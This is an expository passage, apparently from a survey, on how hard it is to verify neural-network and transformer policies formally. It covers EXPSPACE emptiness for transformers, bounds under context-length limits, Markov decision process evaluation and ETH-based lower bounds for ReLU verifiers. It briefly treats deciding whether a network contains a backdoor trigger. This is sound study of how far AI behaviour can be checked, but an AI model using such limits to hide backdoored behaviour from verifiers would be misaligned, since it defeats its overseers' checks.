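Background knowledge about the policy can also defeat the argument. Suppose the verifier's designer knows that switching a sensor from no to yes never shuts the valve. Then a single run with every sensor at yes settles whether the valve ever opens, because the opponent can no longer pick an arbitrary combination to be the only one that opens it.

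The bound matters most for outside auditors who can send queries to a model but cannot inspect it. It applies only to requirements that allow no exceptions. If the policy is allowed to fail on a small share of inputs, far fewer runs are enough.

### Transformers that read inputs of any length

An unconditional bound on white-box verifiers requires a different approach. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves one for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. The bound follows from the fact that a transformer of fixed size can read a sequence of symbols of any length.

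The proof applies to a simplified transformer with *unique hard attention*. Each symbol in the input starts as a short list of numbers. In an attention layer, each position receives a copy of the numbers from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score among those that a *mask* leaves visible (for example, only earlier ones). A fixed rule settles ties by choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost position. Other layers apply the ReLU function at each position separately. The transformer *accepts* the input if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive. Deployed language models instead use *softmax attention*, which blends the numbers from all visible positions.

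For verification, "accept" can stand for "take the forbidden action", so the transformer is safe exactly when no input of any length makes it accept. Deciding whether this holds is the *emptiness* problem.

The proof starts with a counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a program, which they then translate into a transformer, that accepts only inputs of the form

0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

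where each block holds a four-bit number and a letter. At each # sign, an attention layer looks back to the previous # sign and checks that the number has gone up by one. Further checks make sure that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111. Every accepted input therefore counts all the way from 0 to 15, which takes 96 symbols. With N-bit numbers, the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N, but the shortest accepted input has 2^N blocks. At N = 20, that is more than a million blocks.

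To make inputs *doubly* exponentially long, the construction resets the count to zero each time it reaches the top. This divides the input into rows of 2^N blocks. An attention layer can score positions by how many bits of their block number match the current block's number, breaking ties in favour of the rightmost. It then selects the block in the same column of the previous row. So a small transformer can compare every letter with its neighbour in the row and with the letter in the same column one row earlier.

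This is enough to check the record of a computation. A *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works on a tape of cells and changes only one cell at each step. One row of the input can hold the contents of the tape, and the next row can hold the tape one step later. If every letter fits its neighbours, the whole input is a correct record of the machine's run. (Bergsträßer and colleagues express the rules as a puzzle in which square tiles must match along their edges.)

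They apply this to a machine that treats its tape as a binary number with 2^n digits and keeps adding one until every digit is 1. For n = 10, the number has 1,024 digits and the machine counts to about 1.8 × 10^308. The transformer that recognises this run has size polynomial in n, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) rows.

The same construction works for any machine with exponential memory. A program can quickly write down a transformer that accepts exactly the records of runs in which the machine outputs yes, so deciding whether the transformer accepts anything also decides the machine's output. Every problem in EXPSPACE therefore reduces to emptiness. In the other direction, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any such transformer into a formula of *linear temporal logic*, which engineers use to state requirements like "every request is followed by a reply". The formula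 is at most exponentially longer than the transformer, and a known procedure tests whether any sequence satisfies it, using memory polynomial in the formula's length. Emptiness can therefore be decided with exponential memory, which makes it EXPSPACE-complete.

The same is true of *equivalence*, the question of whether two transformers accept exactly the same inputs. A developer faces this question when trying to prove that compressing a model hasn't changed its behaviour. Equivalence is at least as hard as emptiness, because a transformer accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always rejects.

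The exponential bound now follows from the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problem needs 2^n memory on instances of length n. Suppose the reduction turns such an instance into a transformer whose description has s bits, where s is at most n^k. If a verifier could decide emptiness in 2^(s^c) memory for some c smaller than 1/k, running the reduction and then the verifier would solve the original problem in about 2^(n^(ck)) memory. Since ck is less than 1, this contradicts the theorem. Every sound and complete verifier therefore needs about 2^(s^(1/k)) memory in the worst case, and at least as much time.

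Bergsträßer and colleagues add that, under standard assumptions, the problem takes doubly exponential time. Only singly exponential growth is proved without assumptions, because nobody has proved that a problem needing exponential memory must take more than exponential time.

These transformers are hard to verify because they are so short. Checking emptiness or equivalence takes only polynomial time for a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine that reads its input once and stores only which of its listed states it is in. But the smallest automaton that matches the counting transformer has a number of states doubly exponential in the transformer's size. A check that is fast relative to the automaton's size is therefore extremely slow relative to the transformer's, just as checking a table of outputs can be slow relative to the length of the one-line rule that generates it.

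The lower bound holds even if every number in the transformer is a small integer, but it depends on the type of attention. If masks show only earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost, the complexity of the emptiness problem drops to NEXP, a class inside EXPSPACE. The construction fails in this case because it needs the most recent block with a given number, and leftmost tie-breaking finds the first. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax transformers can be at fixed precision, so their lower bound doesn't automatically cover the models that companies deploy. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such succinct transformers, and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might be easier to verify.

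### What a limit on length changes

A deployed language model's context window limits the length of its input, so an input with 2^1024 rows is impossible. A window of a million symbols can't hold even one row of the construction if the block numbers have 16 bits, because the row's 65,536 blocks of 18 symbols come to about 1.18 million. With 8-bit block numbers, the window can hold 390 rows, which record 390 steps of a machine with 256 memory cells. If a transformer's shortest forbidden input is longer than its window, the transformer is safe in use, and a verifier shouldn't reject it for inputs it can never receive.

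The right question is whether any input of at most L symbols makes the transformer accept. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) determines how hard this is to answer. Its transformers also use hard attention, but they can compute with the numerical position of each symbol and have small neural networks inside the scoring step. Without a limit on length, emptiness for these transformers is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Any limit makes the problem decidable, and the complexity class then depends on how the limit is written.

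If L is written in unary, a limit of a million takes a million marks, and the problem is NP-complete. The forbidden input serves as the certificate, since it is no longer than the written limit and running the transformer on it takes polynomial time. If L is written in binary, the forbidden input can be exponentially longer than the written limit, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, in which certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. Because NEXP contains EXP, the time hierarchy theorem implies, without any unproven assumptions, that every sound and complete verifier needs exponential time.

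Both versions involve the same transformers, the same inputs and the same amount of computation, but the two results measure that computation against different sizes. The NEXP result describes growth in the number of binary digits in L, and doubling a context window from one million to two million symbols adds only one digit. A developer who wants to know how verification time grows with the context window needs a result about growth in L itself. The only such result is NP-completeness, which rules out polynomial time if P ≠ NP but does not prove exponential growth.

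The growth theorems are even less informative about a single product line with a fixed window length L. The number of possible inputs is then constant, so the time needed to try them all is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a window of a million, however, there are about 10^4,700,000 inputs, so brute force is hopeless even though the time it takes doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network.

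Limiting the precision of the numbers has an effect similar to limiting the input length with a bound written in binary. Sälzer and colleagues consider transformers that store every number in a fixed number of bits and encode positions in a repeating pattern, as many practical models do. Such a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts a very long input, we can cut stretches out of the middle without changing the result, until the input is at most exponentially long. This puts emptiness in NEXP. The doubly exponential inputs of Bergsträßer and colleagues rely on masks, which this model lacks. If designers may choose the position codes freely, the problem is also NEXP-hard, so the cost of verification again grows exponentially, without any unproven assumptions. Sälzer and colleagues prove hardness only for hard attention and say it's unclear whether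 the results carry over to softmax.

### Environments with more states than anyone can list

Many policies act repeatedly in an environment that changes in response. The policy and its environment together form a system that moves from state to state, and *model checking* is the standard way to verify such a system. In its simplest form, a program checks every state the system can reach against the specification. The main difficulty is *state explosion*. Ten warehouse robots that can each be in 100 positions have 10^20 possible arrangements. Checking a million arrangements a second would take about 3.2 million years. Adding an eleventh robot multiplies the time by 100 but barely lengthens the description of the warehouse.

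State explosion shows only that one method of verification is slow, although it is often cited as proof that verification takes exponential time. Deciding whether a system with n yes/no variables and a short update rule ever reaches a bad state is PSPACE-complete. A program can follow the system from one state to the next, storing only the current state and a step counter instead of all 2^n states. This program may still run for an exponential number of steps, but nobody has proved that every method must, because that would require proving that P and PSPACE differ, which is an open problem.

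Verifying some richer systems provably takes exponential time. In *Safety Verification of Parameterized Systems under Release-Acquire*, Godbole, Krishna and Meyer (2021) study programs in which many threads run at once and share memory under release-acquire, a set of rules used in the programming language C++ for when one thread sees what another has written. Their systems have any number of identical threads plus a few special ones. If the special threads contain no loops, verification is PSPACE-complete. If one of them may loop, verification is NEXP-complete, so the time it takes is provably exponential in the length of the program. If two may loop, earlier work gives a lower bound that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If the identical threads can also use an instruction that lets one of them claim a lock, no algorithm works in every case.

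This example is about concurrent software in general, and a learned policy may have none of these features. But it shows how much the answer can depend on a detail that a designer might consider minor, such as whether one more thread may contain a loop.

### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Researchers usually model an environment that involves chance as a *Markov decision process*. In each state the policy chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. If the description lists every state separately, a program can compute the best policy in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that this problem is among the hardest in P.

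*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) considers environments described by yes/no facts. Such a description can be exponentially shorter than a list of states, since 300 facts give 2^300 states. In the paper's example, somebody wants to build a sand castle, and there are four states because the two facts are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. An attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and an attempt to build a castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging twice and then building succeeds with probability (3/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.4375.

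They use *evaluate* to mean deciding whether a given plan reaches the goal with probability above some threshold θ, which is a verification problem. They also study the problem of deciding whether such a plan exists.

| Question about an environment described by facts | Complexity | Exponential outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan, which has no loops, succeed with probability above θ? | PP-complete | Not proved |
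| Does this plan, which may have loops, succeed with probability above θ? | PSPACE-complete | Not proved |
| Does any small plan without loops succeed with probability above θ? | NP^PP-complete | Not proved |
| Does any small plan with loops succeed with probability above θ? | PSPACE-complete | Not proved |
| Does any plan of any size succeed with probability above θ? | EXP-complete | Yes |

(NP^PP contains the problems that a machine can solve by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of a solver for PP.)

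The first two rows are about verification, and neither has an exponential lower bound proved without assumptions. For plans without loops, Littman and colleagues prove hardness using an environment with a single action, which sets the variables of a logical formula at random and reaches the goal if the formula is true. The one-step plan succeeds with probability above one half exactly when most settings satisfy the formula, and deciding whether they do is PP-complete. For plans with loops, the single action runs one step of a simulated computer that uses the facts as its memory. The plan repeats this action until the computer accepts, which may take exponentially many steps.

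Only the problem in the last row provably takes exponential time, since EXP is the only one of these classes known to differ from P. But that problem is finding a policy, and the only successful policies in such an environment may be too long to write down. Once somebody has built a policy of reasonable size, judging its chance of success is a problem in PSPACE.

Proving an exponential bound for the evaluation problems would be very hard, because any proof that a problem in PSPACE takes more than polynomial time would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, a question that has been open for decades. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) describes a related case, the problem of deciding whether some policy within a given size limit, written in binary, achieves a given reward. If P = PSPACE, this problem is in P, so a proof that it is EXP-hard would also separate P from PSPACE.

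However, a different specification can change this result. Suppose a policy must be optimal, meaning that no other policy does better. Take any environment from the last row of the table and add an initial choice between entering it and taking a lottery that reaches the goal with probability exactly θ. The one-line policy "take the lottery" is optimal exactly when no policy succeeds in the original environment with probability above θ. Even for a policy this short, confirming optimality therefore requires solving an EXP-complete problem, which takes exponential time without any unproven assumption. Comparing a policy with every alternative takes much more computation than checking the policy's own behaviour.

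A short description doesn't always make a problem harder. Littman and colleagues show this for plans that leave the order of some steps open. If the value of such a plan is its average over the possible orders, evaluating it is PP-complete whether the environment is described as a list of states or a set of facts. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) considers a subtler case, where the states are listed but the number of time steps H is written in binary. Unrolling the process over H steps gives an exponentially deep structure, but each layer stays small, so the standard argument that a succinct description makes a problem harder doesn't apply. Finding an optimal policy is still EXP-hard, but the proof requires a different argument.

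Each combination of policy type and description therefore needs its own proof. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) covers many of these combinations, both for evaluating a policy and for deciding whether a good one exists. The memory required ranges from logarithmic, for problems that are easy and run well on parallel computers, to exponential.

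### A small network applied over and over

A neural controller whose output feeds back into its next input combines the two sources of difficulty, a compact network and many time steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that even a very small network is enough to make verification difficult. The paper considers a ReLU network of width 4, which turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones and is applied repeatedly to its own output. The specification defines a starting region and a forbidden region, and the verifier must decide whether any point in the starting region leads into the forbidden region within T steps.

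The problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. In the binary case, the cost of verification grows exponentially with the combined length of the network's description and the digits of T, and this holds without any unproven assumption. For comparison, Wurm (2026) records in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checks such as monotonicity are coNP-complete when a feedforward network runs only once on an input of fixed length. No unconditional bound is known for that case.

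The proof encodes the tape of a Turing machine as a number, writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. For example, the tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Multiplying by 4 moves the next digit to the front, so the network can shift the tape with simple arithmetic. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 puts a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3. A ReLU network needs this gap because its output changes continuously with its input.

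A realistic specification covers a whole region of starting points, and because of the gap, almost all of them contain forbidden digits and don't represent any tape. Earlier constructions didn't guarantee what the network does from such a point, so a run from there might have reached the forbidden region. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number as a flag that rises above zero the first time the simulation reads a forbidden digit and stays above zero. The forbidden region includes only points where the flag is zero, so a run that has read a forbidden digit can't enter it.

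The construction needs exact arithmetic because each shift multiplies any error by 4. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits, so the simulated tape would run out after 26 cells. More generally, if each of the four numbers has b bits and b counts towards the size of the problem, a program can try the starting points one after another, following each for T steps and reusing the same memory. That puts the problem in PSPACE, so the unconditional bound no longer applies.

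Allowing a margin for rounding errors also weakens the result. Bournez and colleagues study a version for networks of width 6 with smooth activation functions, in which the verifier may give either answer when the outcome is close to the boundary. They prove that this version is NP-complete when T is written in unary, but leave the binary case open.

They also leave open what happens at width 2 (width 1 is easy) and for networks that never magnify differences between inputs. Some architectures enforce this property to keep repeated application stable. The proof depends on a network amplifying ever finer digits of its starting point, which these networks can't do. Bournez and colleagues believe that the cost of verifying them is no longer provably exponential, but they have no proof. The question is also open for networks produced by ordinary training.

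## Exponential growth proved under the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most networks that people want to verify run once on a fixed-length input, such as a camera frame or a set of sensor readings. No one has proved without assumptions that a white-box verifier needs exponential time for such a network. The best lower bounds instead assume that 3-SAT is hard. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, the worst-case time for exact verification grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The October algorithms refute ETH if they are correct, but a slightly weaker bound still holds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH).

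### Activation patterns

A ReLU unit adds a constant, called the *bias*, to the weighted sum of its inputs. If this total is positive, the unit is *active*. Otherwise, it outputs zero and is *inactive*. An *activation pattern* lists which of a network's N units are active, so there are at most 2^N patterns.

Within a single pattern, active units pass on their totals unchanged and inactive units contribute nothing, so the network reduces to one linear formula. An input produces the pattern exactly when it satisfies N linear inequalities, one for each unit. Deciding whether any such input breaks a requirement such as "the output stays below 5" is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. A verifier can therefore check each requirement by solving one linear program per pattern, or at most 2^N in total.

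This also shows why verification is in coNP. A counterexample needs only an activation pattern and the requirement that fails. As Wurm notes, anyone can then confirm the failure by solving one linear program.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Verification, the opposite question, is therefore coNP-complete. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the counterexample problem remains NP-complete for very simple networks, including some with only one layer of ReLU units.

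Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, under the hypothesis, one hidden layer and a single output number are enough for verification time to grow exponentially. They also showed that restricting the inputs to a small region doesn't make verification easier. The networks in their proof have no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If any input produces a positive output, so do scaled-down copies of it, however close to zero. Adding biases can move this small region anywhere. In the worst case, checking a network on slight variations of one photograph is therefore as hard as checking it on every possible input.

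These results rule out polynomial-time verification if P ≠ NP, but they don't show that verification takes exponential time. Proving that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis requires a reduction from 3-SAT that produces a network about the same size as the formula.

### A network that scores a formula

Soltanalian (2026) gives a reduction of this kind in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Soltanalian uses it to show that verification stays hard when small random noise changes the weights, but the reduction also leads to a short proof of an exponential bound.

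Each variable of the formula becomes an input between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). An entry "x" in a clause has the value x, and an entry "not x" has the value 1 − x. The network has one hidden layer with four ReLU units for each clause:

- Three units, one for each entry, compute ReLU(value − 1/2). The output adds 2/3 of each result.
- The fourth unit computes ReLU(average value − 1/3). The output subtracts this result.

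When every input is 0 or 1, the clause's score depends only on how many of its entries are true.

| True entries in the clause | Added by the first three units | Subtracted by the fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The network's output is the sum of these scores, so a setting that leaves u of the m clauses unsatisfied gives an output of (m − u)/3.

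The verifier must also cover inputs such as 0.3, so the proof has to show that they never score higher. Let L be the average value of a clause's three entries. Let D be the sum of their distances from the nearest whole number, so that values of 0.3 and 0.7 each count as 0.3. Because 2 · ReLU(y) equals y + |y|, the first three units together add exactly L − D/3. The fourth unit subtracts whatever part of L exceeds 1/3. The clause's score is therefore

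min(L, 1/3) − D/3,

which is never more than 1/3.

Rounding every input to the nearest whole number, with 1/2 rounding up, never lowers the total. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its entries had a value of at most 1/2 before, which was also its distance from the nearest whole number. L was therefore D/3, and the clause scored at most 0. A clause that is true after rounding scored at most 1/3 before and scores exactly 1/3 after. The network's maximum output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any setting leaves false.

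The network's maximum output is m/3 if some setting satisfies the formula, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. The network therefore meets the specification "the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3" exactly when the formula has no solution, so any sound and complete verifier for such networks solves 3-SAT.

Soltanalian also checked the formula for the maximum against an independent optimisation program on 18 random 3-SAT instances, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLUs. The two agreed to within about 10^−14. The reduction doesn't depend on this network design. Wurm describes a network with two hidden layers that counts satisfied clauses and uses 4n + 2m + 1 units for n variables and m clauses.

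### An example with eight clauses

Three variables allow eight different clauses, from (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) to (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃). A formula that contains all eight has no solution, because every setting fails exactly one of them. For example, setting all three variables to no fails (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and satisfies the other seven. Soltanalian turns this formula into a network with 32 ReLUs, whose maximum output is 7/3.

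A second network replaces the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) with a duplicate of one of the other seven. Setting every variable to no then satisfies all eight clauses, so the maximum output rises to 8/3. If the specification requires that the output never exceed 5/2, a verifier must approve the first network and reject the second, although they differ only in the four units for one clause.

Anyone can solve this example by trying all eight settings. Nobody could try every setting of 300 variables, but the verifier still has to find out whether any setting satisfies the last remaining clause.

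### From clauses to an exponential bound

ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables n, but the network's size depends on the number of clauses m. A formula with 100 variables can have up to 1,293,600 different clauses, which would give a network with about 5.2 million ReLUs. A verifier that took 2^(N/1000) steps would need about 2^5174 steps for this network, far more than the 2^100 needed to try every setting of the variables. This argument therefore doesn't show that such a verifier would contradict ETH.

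The *sparsification lemma* of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane closes this gap. For every constant a > 0, there is a constant C such that an algorithm can split any 3-SAT formula on n variables into at most 2^(an) formulas with at most Cn clauses each. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does. The splitting takes about 2^(an) steps.

The proof of the lemma looks for entries that many clauses share. If x₁ appears in a thousand clauses, there are two cases. Either x₁ is true and all thousand clauses are satisfied, or x₁ is false and each of them loses an entry. Both cases leave a much simpler formula, so the algorithm doesn't need to branch many times before few clauses remain. (Some clauses end up with fewer than three entries, but repeating an entry makes them long enough for the network.)

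The exponential bound now takes four steps.

1. Suppose ETH holds, so for some constant c > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) time.
2. Apply the lemma with a = c/2. This produces at most 2^(cn/2) formulas, each with at most Cn clauses.
3. Turn each formula into a network. With four ReLUs per clause, each network has N ≤ 4Cn.
4. Suppose a verifier takes 2^(δN) time, with δ = c/(8C). It then takes at most 2^(cn/2) time on each network, and checking all of them takes at most 2^(cn/2) · 2^(cn/2) = 2^(cn).

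The last step contradicts ETH. So if ETH holds, no sound and complete verifier can check every ReLU network with N units in 2^(δN) time, even if every network has one hidden layer and one output. Factors polynomial in n don't affect the argument. Trying every activation pattern requires solving about 2^N linear programs, so the upper and lower bounds are both exponential in N and differ only in the constant in the exponent.

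Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove a similar result for a different property, *injectivity*, which means that different inputs always produce different outputs. Given a layer with m ReLUs and d inputs, no algorithm can decide whether it has this property in 2^o(m+d) time if ETH holds, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than m + d. They start from a colouring problem whose ETH bound is already stated in terms of the number of constraints instead of variables, so they don't have to sparsify formulas themselves.

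*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves an earlier bound, for estimating how robust a network with n hidden units is around an input. The estimate only has to be correct to within a factor of about ln n, which is about 14 for a million units. The paper shows that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can produce such an estimate in 2^o(n^c) time for some constant c > 0, but it doesn't give the value of c. For a million units, n^c is 1,000 if c is 1/2 and only about 4 if c is 1/10, so this bound may grow much more slowly than the bound for exact answers.

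### What remains if ETH is false

If the October algorithms are correct, the bound of 2^(δN) no longer has a proof. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) would also be false, because it implies ETH. SETH states that the time needed to solve the satisfiability problem approaches 2^n as clauses get longer.

The reduction still works under SH, which Brunner and colleagues showed is enough for most such arguments. The sparsification lemma needs a small adjustment, because 2^(an) formulas would be too many for any fixed a. If a shrinks slowly as n grows, the number of formulas stays low enough, but the number of clauses in each grows slightly faster than n, which makes the exponent in the bound slightly smaller. Therefore, for every ε > 0, no sound and complete verifier runs in 2^(N^(1−ε)) time on all ReLU networks. With a million units and ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 871,000 instead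 of a million.

The October algorithms don't directly provide a faster verifier either. They can handle networks built from formulas, because a program can recover the formula from the weights and solve it. For a general network, the verifier would have to encode all the arithmetic as a 3-SAT formula, and the extra variables for the bits of intermediate results could add more running time than the small amount the algorithms save.

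### Growth with inputs and layers

The bound depends on how size is measured. In Soltanalian's construction, each clause adds at most 14 weights and biases, so the bound is exponential in the number of nonzero parameters as well as in the number of neurons. But many programs store a layer as a full table with an entry for every pair of input and neuron, even if the weight is zero. For 1,000 variables and 2,500 clauses, this table has 10 million entries, of which fewer than 35,000 are nonzero. The bound is exponential only in the square root of the number of entries in the full table.

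The number of inputs matters even more. The hard networks need one input for each variable, so larger ones have more inputs. With few inputs, most activation patterns never occur. The network with 32 ReLUs has about 4.3 billion conceivable patterns, but each ReLU switches on at a plane in three-dimensional space, and 32 planes divide that space into at most 5,489 pieces. Soltanalian found the exact maximum of noisy versions of this network by considering the 8,436 ways to choose three planes from these 32 and the six faces of the cube of allowed inputs.

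Froese and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm in their paper on zonotope containment. The units of the first hidden layer divide the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the network's computation so far is linear in the input, so the units of the next layer also switch at flat boundaries and divide the piece further. After the last hidden layer, the algorithm solves one linear program per requirement on each final piece. With d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most w units in each hidden layer, this takes w^((ℓ−1)d) time, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

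| Inputs (d) | Layers (ℓ) | Exponent (ℓ−1)d | w^((ℓ−1)d) for w = 1,000 | Effect of doubling w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10^6 | × 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 10^15 | × 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 10^30 | × 1,024 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 10^60 | × about 1 million |

The exponent soon becomes so high that the algorithm is useless for most networks.

Froese and colleagues prove that, if ETH holds, no algorithm runs in f(d) · S^g(d) time when g grows more slowly than d, however fast f grows. Here d is the number of inputs and S is the size of the network's description in bits. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer. It rules out a running time such as 2^d · S^2, where the exponent of S is constant, and also exponents such as the square root of d. For a network with 20 inputs and a description of 1 million bits, 2^d · S^2 is about 10^18 steps, whereas S^d is 10^120.

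The proof uses the *clique* problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that all have edges to one another. This version of the problem divides the nodes into k groups, and the clique must include one node from each. The network has one input per group, whose value selects a node from that group. For example, three groups might have the node labels {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21}. Every pair of these labels has a different sum, so a sum of 9 can only come from nodes 1 and 8.

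Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The network uses one spike for each label, which peaks when an input matches that label, and one for each edge, which peaks when a pair of inputs has the right sum. With three groups, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the required clique (3 from the nodes and 3 from the edges) and otherwise stays at 5 or below. Adding nodes or edges makes the network larger but doesn't add inputs. Under ETH, finding a clique of size k takes time with an exponent proportional to k, so the verifier's running time must have an exponent proportional to the number of inputs, d.

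A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify if it has many layers, because one input can encode several choices. For example, the number 725 can encode three choices, and a network can extract the digits one layer at a time by finding the 7, subtracting 700, finding the 2 and so on. Froese and colleagues use this to show that verifying a network with only one input is NP-hard if its depth is unlimited. Under ETH, the exponent in the verification time must then grow in proportion to the number of layers.

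These two bounds alone would allow an exponent as small as ℓ + d. For a network with ten layers and ten inputs, that is 20, compared with 90 for the algorithm above. A third result rules this out by splitting the choices between inputs and layers. For example, 100 choices fit into ten inputs with ten digits each, and about ten layers can unpack them. If ETH holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to (ℓ + d)^2 when depth and dimension increase together, which matches (ℓ − 1)d up to a constant factor. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could achieve w^(cd) for some c below 1. With 20 inputs, c = 1/2 would reduce w^20 to w^10.

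A weaker lower bound holds under a weaker assumption than ETH. The clique reduction also shows that verifying networks with one hidden layer is *W[1]-hard* in the number of inputs. This rules out any running time of the form f(d) · S^k with a fixed k, provided that the clique problem has no algorithm of the corresponding form. ETH implies that it has none, but nobody has shown the converse, so this assumption might hold even if ETH is false. However, the assumption is not enough to show that the exponent of S must grow as fast as d.

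### Why nobody can yet drop the assumption

If P = NP, every problem in coNP also has a polynomial-time algorithm, including the verification of ReLU networks. A proof that this verification takes more than polynomial time would therefore imply that P ≠ NP. A proof that it takes exponential time would imply the stronger result that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(n^c) time for some c > 0, because verification reduces to 3-SAT with only a polynomial increase in size.

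Proving an unconditional superpolynomial lower bound for harder specifications would also settle open questions in complexity theory. Wurm considers *backdoors*, where the question is whether some trigger works on every input. If the trigger comes from a finite alphabet, this question is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class one level above NP and coNP. If P = NP, this class also equals P, so such a bound would prove that P ≠ NP. Wurm also considers networks whose weights may vary within a range, as they might after a memory fault. Verifying these networks is in a class contained in PSPACE, so a superpolynomial lower bound would prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

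Several known barriers make such proofs difficult. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay identified the first, *relativization*, in 1975. Proofs like those of the hierarchy theorems still work if every program can consult a device that instantly answers questions of some fixed kind. Baker, Gill and Solovay described one such device that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no proof of this type can settle whether P equals NP. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified the second barrier, *natural proofs*, in the 1990s. Many proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function rely on an easily tested property that most functions have but that no function computed by small circuits has. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, this approach cannot work against general circuits, because the test would distinguish those functions from random ones. In 2008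 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added *algebrization*, which extends the first barrier to proofs that translate logical formulas into polynomials.

One way to prove P ≠ NP is to show that some problem in NP with n-bit inputs needs more logic gates than any polynomial in n. Known lower bounds are far weaker. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that an explicitly defined function of n bits needs about 3.1n gates, which was a record for general circuits. The October results don't bring a proof closer, because a faster algorithm is an upper bound. The claimed proofs of VP ≠ VNP are lower bounds, but only for an algebraic model of computation.

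### The constant in the exponent

Even if ETH is true, the bound implies only that verification takes at least 2^(δN) time for some δ > 0. Both 2^N and 2^(N/1000) are exponential, but verification that takes 2^(N/1000) time is far faster at the same size.

| ReLUs (N) | 2^(N/1000) | 2^N |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | about 10^301 |
| 20,000 | about 1 million | about 4 × 10^6,020 |
| 50,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 3 × 10^15,051 |
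| 1,000,000 | about 10^301 | about 10^301,030 |

A verifier that took 2^(N/1000) steps, running at a million steps a second, would check a network with 20,000 ReLUs in about a second but would need 36 years for one with 50,000.

The proof gives δ = c/(8C), and both constants make δ small. ETH doesn't specify c, and the known values of C in the sparsification lemma are very large. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.1 and C is 1,000. Then δ is 1/80,000, and the lower bound for a network with a million ReLUs is about 5,800 steps, which is less than the time needed to read the network's weights.

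SH provides even less information about networks of any particular size. It is consistent with a verifier that takes 2^(N/1000) steps, because N/1000 eventually exceeds N^c for every c below 1. For c = 0.99, this happens only when N exceeds 10^300.

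## The view that real policies are easier to check than the worst case

The lower bounds for ReLU networks rely on networks built to encode a logic formula or a graph puzzle, which nobody would use to fly an aircraft. The policies people want to verify are trained on data, and their designers usually want them to be easy to check. These policies could all be easy to verify even if the hardest network of each size takes exponential time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifiers can perform reasonably well in practice even though the problem is NP-complete.

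Other problems that are hard in the worst case have turned out to be easier in practice. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but chip designers routinely solve large logic formulas that arise from real circuits. The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on some specially constructed examples but is fast on almost everything else. There is also reason to expect trained networks to be easier to check, because a network that has learned to treat similar inputs similarly will often use most of its units in the same way throughout a small region of inputs. That leaves a verifier with few cases to consider. Yao's point about edge cases doesn't count against this view, since a complete verifier covers every input.

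### Branch and bound

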